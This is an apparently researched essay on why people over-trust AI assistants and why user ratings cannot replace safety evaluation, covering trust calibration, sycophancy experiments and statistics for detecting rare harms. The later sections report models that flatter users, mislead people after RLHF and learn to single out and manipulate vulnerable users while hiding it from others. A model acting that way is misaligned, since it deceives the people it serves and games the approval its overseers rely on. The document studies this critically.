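With feedback, students relied far less on an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). In an earlier experiment in the series, which used questions students were unsure about, the good and bad assistants persuaded 90% and 89% of students who got no feedback. Those students rated the bad assistant as wrong somewhat more often, but they followed it just as much.

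Feedback did not guarantee good judgement either. When students were unsure of their own answer, 61% still followed an assistant they had just seen get four out of four answers wrong. Feedback about a good record also seems to have made students more likely to accept the assistant's final error, since 67% accepted it, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback. Learning that the assistant was usually right didn't help them recognise when it was wrong.

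Jones and colleagues found that trust in the assistant started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. They had expected it to start low and grow as the assistant proved reliable. In another of their experiments, people followed advice from language models more often than advice from humans (83% against 65%).

Some of the study's conditions made it hard for people to learn how far to trust the model. The researchers had told it to be as persuasive as possible, and had picked questions that people answer little better than by guessing. Programmers can tell something is wrong when their code crashes, so the results apply best to advice that people can't check. But an assistant that is always wrong should be easier to see through than one that is wrong once in 20 answers, so in that respect real products are harder to learn from.

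### Trust carries over between tasks

People who use one chatbot for everything also need to learn where it is weak. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed across three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how accurate it would be in future. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People who see a chatbot write good emails may therefore trust its medical advice somewhat more, without evidence that the advice is accurate.

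Within each task, people changed their estimates about half as much as they should have. The researchers' standard for this was

new estimate = (*S* × old estimate + successes) ÷ (*S* + number of answers seen)

where *S* is how many past observations the old estimate is worth. Suppose *S* is 10 and someone expects 80% accuracy, then sees the AI get five out of ten answers right. The estimate should fall to (8 + 5) ÷ 20 = 65%. Moving half as far would leave it at about 73%, still well above what the person had just seen.

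*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that 67% of estimates didn't change after feedback. When people did change an estimate, they moved it by nearly the right amount. The 67% figure makes people seem more stubborn than they were. In the example above, a single success should raise the estimate only from 80% to 82%, and plenty of people wouldn't bother to report such a small change. A single failure should lower it to 73%, and people were more likely to change their estimate after bigger surprises.

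### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by its wording, and they aren't good at it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read models' explanations and estimate how likely the answers were to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

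The researchers also took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and calculated how often the right one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50%. People managed about 59% to 60%, while the models' own internal probabilities managed 75% to 78%. The models therefore held information about their likely mistakes that their explanations didn't pass on. (They were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old by now, so the size of the gap may have changed.)

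Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, as it should. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people estimated more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve. People often had no better answer to give. In the original experiments, when they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

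*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested, including Japanese, in which GPT-4o hedged more often than in English. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested numerical confidence scores with 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast images, and found that high scores led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. One likely reason for the difference is how closely the scores matched the AI's real accuracy.

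### When a trusted system fails

When an AI's first suggestions are correct, its later errors can be more dangerous, even for experts. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

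| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points. The suggestions came from the researchers rather than a working product, and errors were common, at 12 in 40. If a system failed only once in 1,000 cases, radiologists would get even less practice at catching its mistakes, but they would also have far fewer to catch.

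The same problem arises when people check the work of AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault or misread evidence of it. Surveys also find that many workers use AI output without checking it.

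People do better when they can easily check the AI's suggestions. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched an image for a hidden letter while a simulated AI drew a box around its suggestion. The boxes helped even when only half were correct, because people could look inside the box and see whether the letter was there. Harder tasks may require a more reliable aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can be worse than none.

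The same paper notes that people often underestimate automation that is good but imperfect, perhaps because they expect perfection and remember each mistake. The radiologists did the opposite. Much of the difference is probably due to whether users notice the errors, since people who see a system's mistakes may use it too little, while people who miss them may rely on it too much.

Most of these experiments were short, and months of use might teach people more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they had learned something about when using AI is appropriate, with most distinguishing professional work from university assessment. But on complex technical tasks, they may have gradually come to rely on AI too much. This evidence is weak because participants weren't getting feedback under controlled conditions, but it doesn't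 support the idea that time alone teaches people how far to trust AI.

### Making people think first

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance by making people think before they see the AI's answer. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

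When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of people followed its suggestion if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they had to think first. Having to think first raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% for people with no AI. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, having to think first made no significant difference to accuracy.

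This study only partly supports its reputation for showing that people dislike the designs that protect them. People found the forcing designs more complex, but their average trust and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. Some evidence for a trade-off comes from a correlation: people handled the AI's errors best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The rest comes from participants who enjoy demanding thought, whose overreliance fell from 77% to 57% and whose wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. Other participants showed no such drop in liking, and the fall in their overreliance was too small to be statistically reliable.

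Later research has applied the idea to other tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several such designs in AI-assisted writing, where an agent proposes a plan before it drafts. It also cites earlier evidence that asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduces overreliance, but warns that too much friction can frustrate users and worsen their performance.

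Another approach is to leave out the AI's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check factual claims on which the AI had low confidence. Showing the AI's verdict made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so average accuracy didn't improve. Showing only the evidence the AI had gathered, along with search results, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. This may be the most promising of these designs because it doesn't make people wait, but they do have to read the evidence, and some would presumably prefer an answer.

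### The choice facing a developer

If a developer adds a prompt that makes every User A behave like User B, the number of wrong answers people act on falls from ten to four in every 100, and the number of acceptances falls by 11%. A manager who judges changes by how often people accept answers would remove the prompt but keep longer explanations, since people find them more convincing whether or not the answers are right.

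Users can also become more satisfied with a system that hasn't become safer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and feel more confident in their decisions, but those decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. This would look like a success on a customer survey. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, argues that fluent, responsive and confident output makes an assistant pleasant to use but also makes users feel less need to check it.

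The conflict is only partial. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the prompts for the few decisions where they would help most, which would spare users most of the annoyance. A developer with a reliable system could also gain from better feedback, because users who can check answers reward accuracy. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, feedback raised reliance on the assistant with a good record and reduced reliance on the one with a bad record. The developer of a weaker system has the opposite interest, and for many questions neither developer knows the right answer in time to tell the user.

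### Popularity as a sign of safety

People also learn about a system from one another. In Lee and See's model of trust, reputation and gossip shape what people believe about automation, along with what they see for themselves. A new user might reason that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can't be very dangerous, or that a company wouldn't be allowed to sell it unless someone had checked it.

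There is little direct evidence that people reason this way about AI. When Venkatesh and colleagues measured social influence, they asked whether other people thought an employee should use the software, not whether it was safe. The Melbourne survey offers an indirect hint, since its figures imply that at least 20% of respondents thought the safeguards around AI were adequate without knowing of any AI law or policy in their own country. Some of them may have had general consumer law in mind. Others may have assumed that companies have to test AI before selling it, as they do with medicine.

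How much popularity should reassure anyone depends on what makes products popular. Imagine that half of all chatbots are safe, and that users can recognise safety well enough for 80% of the safe ones to become popular but only 20% of the unsafe ones. A popular chatbot then has an 80% chance of being safe. Now suppose that users mostly notice usefulness, so that 80% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones become popular. The chance becomes

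(.5 × .80) ÷ (.5 × .80 + .5 × .70) = 53%

That is barely better than the 50% one would assume without knowing how popular the product is. Someone who thinks it is 80% will check the chatbot's answers less, notice fewer errors and pass on a better opinion of it to the next person. The number of users can keep growing this way without anyone learning more about whether the system is safe.

Wide use is useful evidence about frequent, obvious faults, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which drew complaints within days. It is much weaker evidence about errors that are hard to notice, such as a wrong drug dose that looks right. Researchers could test whether people recognize this difference by giving several groups the same chatbot, telling each group a different number of users, planting errors in the answers and counting how many each group catches.

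## Can user acceptance ever stand in for a safety evaluation?

Ratings and return visits can show a developer that a chatbot annoys people, but not that it is safe. Approval could prove safety only if users knew the risks, bore those risks themselves, and reflected any harm in their ratings. The developer would also need enough users to detect rare harms, and a system that hadn't been trained to win approval. These five conditions nearly hold for some everyday faults, but at least one usually fails for the most serious harms.

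### Learning from the risks people already take

The engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* is the best-known attempt to infer from people's behaviour how safe a technology must be. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths through trial, error and correction. Economists call this method revealed preference because it infers what people want from what they do. On this view, if millions of people drive although they know that crashes kill, driving is worth the danger to them.

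Starr compared death rates with estimates of benefit for activities such as driving and flying. He concluded that people accept risks they choose that are roughly 1,000 times as great as the risks others impose on them. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit. By that rule, a technology that became twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

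The approach has advantages. People who reject a system as unsafe have to give up its benefits, whereas anyone can demand perfect safety in a survey. Users also know things about their own lives that a safety tester does not, such as how much it matters to them to get an answer at three in the morning.

Large-scale use can also expose faults that testing misses. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it, but if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it will appear about 500 times a week. Users also bring languages, jobs and problems that no tester thought of. Users complained about ChatGPT's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it.

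### The critics of revealed preference

In 1978 a group of psychologists tested Starr's approach by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the current risks too high, and their ratings showed little systematic relation between risk and benefit. Risk rose with benefit only after the psychologists adjusted the risks to levels the participants would accept. The participants therefore agreed with Starr that a more useful technology could acceptably be more dangerous, but not that society had already struck the right balance.

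The sample was small and politically active, and the participants gave up nothing by asking for more safety. Still, the study shows why use is not the same as approval. A commuter may think the roads are far too dangerous but drive to work every day because there is no bus. Employees whose company builds AI into its software may be in the same position.

Researchers repeated the psychologists' study almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans and found nearly the same ranking of risks. Dread and uncertainty still explained much of how risky things seemed, and dread mattered more than before. People dreaded a danger more when they hadn't chosen it or couldn't control it. A standard based only on death rates leaves these differences out, although Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks captures part of them.

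Other critics rechecked Starr's calculations and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions and his handling of the data. They therefore doubted that any simple formula linked risk to benefit. The factor of eight above deserves little confidence for the same reason.

Trial and error also makes a technology safer only if somebody notices and corrects the errors. A car crash is hard to miss, but users overlook many of a chatbot's mistakes. Starr himself warned that authorities or dogma can influence which risks the public accepts, so he did not regard every accepted risk as a free and informed choice.

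### What people accept and what is acceptable

In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) separates two ideas that policymakers often confuse. Social acceptance means that a community accepts a technology or merely tolerates it. Ethical acceptability is a judgement about the technology that takes its moral problems into account. A community can accept a technology that is ethically unacceptable.

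One of Taebi's examples comes from research by Wigley and Shrader-Frechette on a planned uranium plant in Louisiana. The company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did, but it hadn't told them that the plant would enrich uranium or given them any estimate of the danger. It also consulted communities farther from the proposed sites and left out the opinions of those closest. Counting the nominations would have shown plenty of acceptance among people who didn't know the risk, while leaving out the people who would have faced most of it.

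People may also accept a risk because they have few alternatives. Taebi worries that if national consent were the only test for where to store nuclear waste, rich countries would regularly send theirs to poorer ones, which are more likely to need the money. The uninsured woman in Navigator Research's focus group, who uses AI to decide whether to see a doctor, is in a similar position. A chatbot may be better than nothing for her, but her use of it doesn't show that its advice is good enough for someone in her situation.

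Taebi still wants experts to take the public's views into account, because people have a moral right to know about a risk and have a say in it, they disagree about values, and they often understand local conditions better than outsiders do. He therefore proposes moving back and forth between people's judgements of particular cases, general principles and moral theory until the three fit together. For AI, this means users can help decide whether a known risk is worth taking, even though their opinions can't establish how large the risk is.

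*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) criticises a related confusion in law, arguing that the EU treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. It warns that citizens' trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are. A regulator could make this mistake by calling a risk acceptable and expecting the public to trust the system. A developer that relies on ratings makes the reverse mistake by concluding from the public's trust that the risk must be acceptable.

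### Knowing the risk and bearing it

AI users rarely know enough about a system's risks to meaningfully accept them. Most people in Zou's survey didn't know their assistant's training policy, though they could have looked it up. Users have no way to find out how often a new model gives dangerous medical advice if nobody has measured it. They can make an informed choice about that risk only after a safety evaluation, so their acceptance can't replace one.

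People can also mistake flattery for a neutral opinion. In experiments that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, participants frequently called chatbots that took their side in a personal conflict "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a preprint on the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people mentioned objectivity about as often whether or not the chatbot had agreed with them. People who considered an adviser more objective were swayed more by its flattery.

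The user isn't always the person at risk, either. If a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to insult his sister, she goes without an apology and can't rate the conversation. A person whose photograph someone turns into a fake nude image never chose to use the image generator. The developer's records contain only users' opinions, even though, by Starr's own reasoning, third parties like these should have far stricter protection than users because they didn't choose the risk.

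In some cases, users both know the risk and bear it themselves. A programmer who asks for a script to rename holiday photos, keeps a backup and checks the result risks little except their own time. If programmers like these keep using the tool, that is fairly good evidence that its errors are tolerable for this purpose, but much weaker evidence that errors in its code would be tolerable in a hospital's computer system.

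### Experiments on flattery

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that approval and harm can rise together. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

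The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as the opposite.

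The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive replies, in points on seven-point scales. The first imagined-conflict experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

| Participants' judgement | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
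| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer that compared these two chatbots by ratings or planned return visits would have chosen the flattering one. Flattery also influenced behaviour in a small way. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

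The ratings also didn't reflect how much the replies influenced people. Participants trusted a reply less and rated its quality lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it changed their minds about the conflict just as much. A reply with a low rating may therefore still have done harm.

The experiments' one large weakness is that they had no neutral chatbot. They compared a flattering chatbot with one that criticised the user, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Criticism may also have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that participants often took them as support.

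Harm to people in the live chats is also less certain, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The case for harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where many people had independently agreed that the writer was at fault. Even there, the experiments measured only brief effects on intentions, not what happened to real relationships.

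A similar problem appears in medicine, where patients are often asked to rate their care. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed a national sample of American adults and found that the most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher death rate than the least satisfied quarter. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most satisfied patients are getting the safest treatment. The study doesn't show that pleasing patients caused the higher death rate, because the most satisfied patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

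### What people reward when they rate replies

Flattery might be a special case, so it helps to look at what people reward in ordinary conversations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Before chatting, they scored the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Safety averaged 80.5, behind helpfulness (89.6), factual accuracy (88.7) and good writing (86.8).

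Up to four models then answered each person's opening message, and the person scored each reply from 1 to 100. The researchers could therefore compare one person's scores for different replies to the same message. The table shows how the score changed when a given feature of a reply increased by one standard deviation, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the reply | Change in score |
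|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the subject of the request | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as repetition | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

The number of warnings in a reply is a poor measure of its safety. In the study, warnings had almost no connection with how safe people thought a reply was, and adding them to a harmless reply, such as a pancake recipe, doesn't make it safer. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people claim to care about safety but don't reward it.

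Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply. Averaged across the seven qualities, people who gave a quality high priority scored models higher when others considered them strong on it, so stated priorities had some influence on ratings. But this measure also relies on opinions, and nobody checked whether following the replies would have hurt anyone.

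The participants also rated the replies they chose on seven qualities. Safety received the highest average score, 85.1, but it ranked fourth as a reason for choosing a reply, with an average of 72.1. Perhaps most of the replies seemed safe enough, so safety seldom decided which one people preferred. If so, ratings contain little information about safety even when raters care about it, because raters can't favor the safer reply when they don't notice a difference.

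Users' lower scores for refusals are harder to interpret. Some refusals are pointless, and users are right to mark them down. Others prevent harm, but the person who wanted the answer may dislike both kinds equally. A developer that looks only at the scores can't tell which refusals to remove.

These results come from old models that gave short answers. The measured features, the model's identity and the order of the replies together explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores, and differences in safety could explain some of the rest. The study is better evidence that raters favor length and formatting than that they ignore safety.

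### How many users a test needs

Even perfectly informed and honest users can't report a harm that none of them has met. Suppose a new version of a chatbot causes severe harm to one user in 100,000 each week, and the developer tries it on 10,000 users for a week. The chance that the test contains no case at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 = .905

The developer would thus see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. A clean result also says surprisingly little about the true rate. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with it, statisticians usually look for the rate *p* at which a clean week would happen only 5% of the time:

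(1 − *p*)^10,000 = .05, or *p* ≈ 3/10,000

This is often called the rule of three because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of users. For a product with 500 million weekly users, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 150,000 people harmed each week. The true figure in this example is 5,000, but the test can't distinguish it from 150,000 or from none.

A bigger test, with 300,000 users, would have a 95% chance of including at least one victim. But the developer may not learn much from a single case, because some harms also happen to people who never used the new version. If the harm is a mental health crisis, for instance, the developer has to show that crises became more common.

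Say that the old version, or life in general, already produces one case per 100,000 users a week, and the new version doubles that to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs approximately

users per version = 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (new rate − old rate)²

= 7.85 × (3/100,000) ÷ (1/100,000)² ≈ 2.4 million

The largest AI companies have enough users for this. But the new version would harm about 24 extra people during the week, and the developer would need to know about every case. At that size, the test is close to an ordinary release. A week-long test would also miss harms that take months to develop, such as dependence on the chatbot.

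Safety testers can find a fault in far fewer tries than ordinary users by choosing what to ask. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks about taking two particular drugs together in a given week, and the chatbot gives one in ten of them a dangerous answer. One user in 100,000 then gets a dangerous answer that week. Testers who think of this question need to ask it only 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, since .9^29 is about .05. Reaching the same chance through ordinary use would take about 300,000 users.

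A safety evaluation loses its advantage over user acceptance when nobody thinks to test for a particular harm. This is the best reason to keep monitoring real use after a release, but monitoring for unexpected harms is a different task from counting thumbs-ups.

### Training a system to raise its score

High ratings are weaker evidence of good answers once a developer has trained a system to earn them, as with the GPT-4o update. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people preferred replies that agreed with them and overestimated how factual assertive replies were. Any training that rewards approval can make a model agree more and sound more certain without making it more accurate.

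In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reading and programming questions to test the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After the training, people with limited time were more likely to believe the model's answers were right, although the answers were no more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers more often, so their approval became a worse guide to the model's accuracy.

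Training on user approval can also concentrate the harm on a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while giving everyone else ordinary replies. Adding safety training sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

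In that case, 98% of users would see nothing wrong, and the other 2% would give high ratings because the manipulation had worked, so the harm would raise the average rating. The experiment can't show how often this happens in real products, because its simulated users are simpler than real people and were designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. But it shows that a developer can't assume harm will lower the score.

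A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of training and using them only for evaluation. This works only if they differ enough from the measures used in training. If a developer trains a model on thumbs-ups and judges it by return visits, flattery may raise both. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require tests of sycophancy before release. A test like theirs compares a model's verdicts with the judgements of people who aren't using it, so flattering the user doesn't improve the result.

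### Using acceptance data well

Acceptance data is most useful as a warning. If thousands of users suddenly complain that a chatbot is telling them to eat spoiled food, the developer has good reason to investigate. But a lack of complaints may mean that nothing is wrong, that few people noticed a problem, or that those who noticed had no reason to complain. A fall in approval therefore deserves attention even if the system passed its safety tests, but high approval shouldn't excuse a failed test.

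Acceptance data may be nearly enough to evaluate frequent faults that users notice and suffer from themselves. An A/B test can quickly show whether an update makes the voice feature cut people off mid-sentence, and few people will suffer much in the meantime. Acceptance data can also show whether a safeguard works in practice. If a warning makes half of all users leave for a less careful rival, it improves safety less than a laboratory test would suggest.

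Feedback can also support a staged release, in which the developer releases a system to a few people first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The table uses the earlier example of a harm that affects one user in 100,000 each week.

| Users in the stage | Chance of at least one case in a week | Expected cases in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
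| 500,000,000 | Virtually certain | 5,000 |

A developer that spent a week at each of the first three stages would almost certainly find the fault after harming about 11 people, instead of 5,000 in the first week of a full release. But this assumes that every case is reported and recognised. If only one in ten is, the chance of finding the fault at the million-user stage drops to 63%. Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. And the developer has to be able to stop the release, which it can't do after publishing a model's weights, because it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

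Detecting incidents requires more than adding up ratings. Trained reviewers could read a sample of the conversations that users rated poorly and some they rated highly, since people deceived by a chatbot may praise it. The developer could also ask some users weeks later whether the advice had worked. For medical questions, a doctor would have to judge the answers too. User feedback would then help the developer find cases to examine, and independent evidence would determine whether they were harmful.

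The following table sets out what acceptance data can contribute to some common claims about safety.

| Claim | What acceptance data can contribute | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The update doesn't cause obvious, frequent failures | Most of the evidence | Basic tests before release |
| Its medical advice is accurate | Some complaints about bad advice | Doctors' assessments of its answers |
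| It doesn't make people dependent on it | Little, since dependent users come back often | Studies that follow users' wellbeing |
| It rarely causes severe harm | Reports of individual cases | Targeted tests and a reliable count of incidents |
| It doesn't help people commit crimes | Almost nothing | Tests by experts who try to misuse it |
| It doesn't harm people who never use it | Almost nothing | Studies of those people, and reports from them |

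Acceptance data alone can never support either of the last two claims. Someone who uses an AI system to write fraudulent emails will be satisfied if the emails work. They may rate the system highly and use it every day, and they would probably rate it lower if the developer stopped it from writing those emails. Adding more users wouldn't help, because ratings from honest people contain no information about the fraud.

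User acceptance can miss harm to third parties because the developer never asks them. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program may not know that the employer used one, while the employer may be delighted with the time it saves. A developer could let people who aren't its customers report harm, which would help a good deal in some cases. But an applicant can report the program only if someone has told them about it, and researchers would still have to compare how it treats similar applicants to learn whether it is biased.
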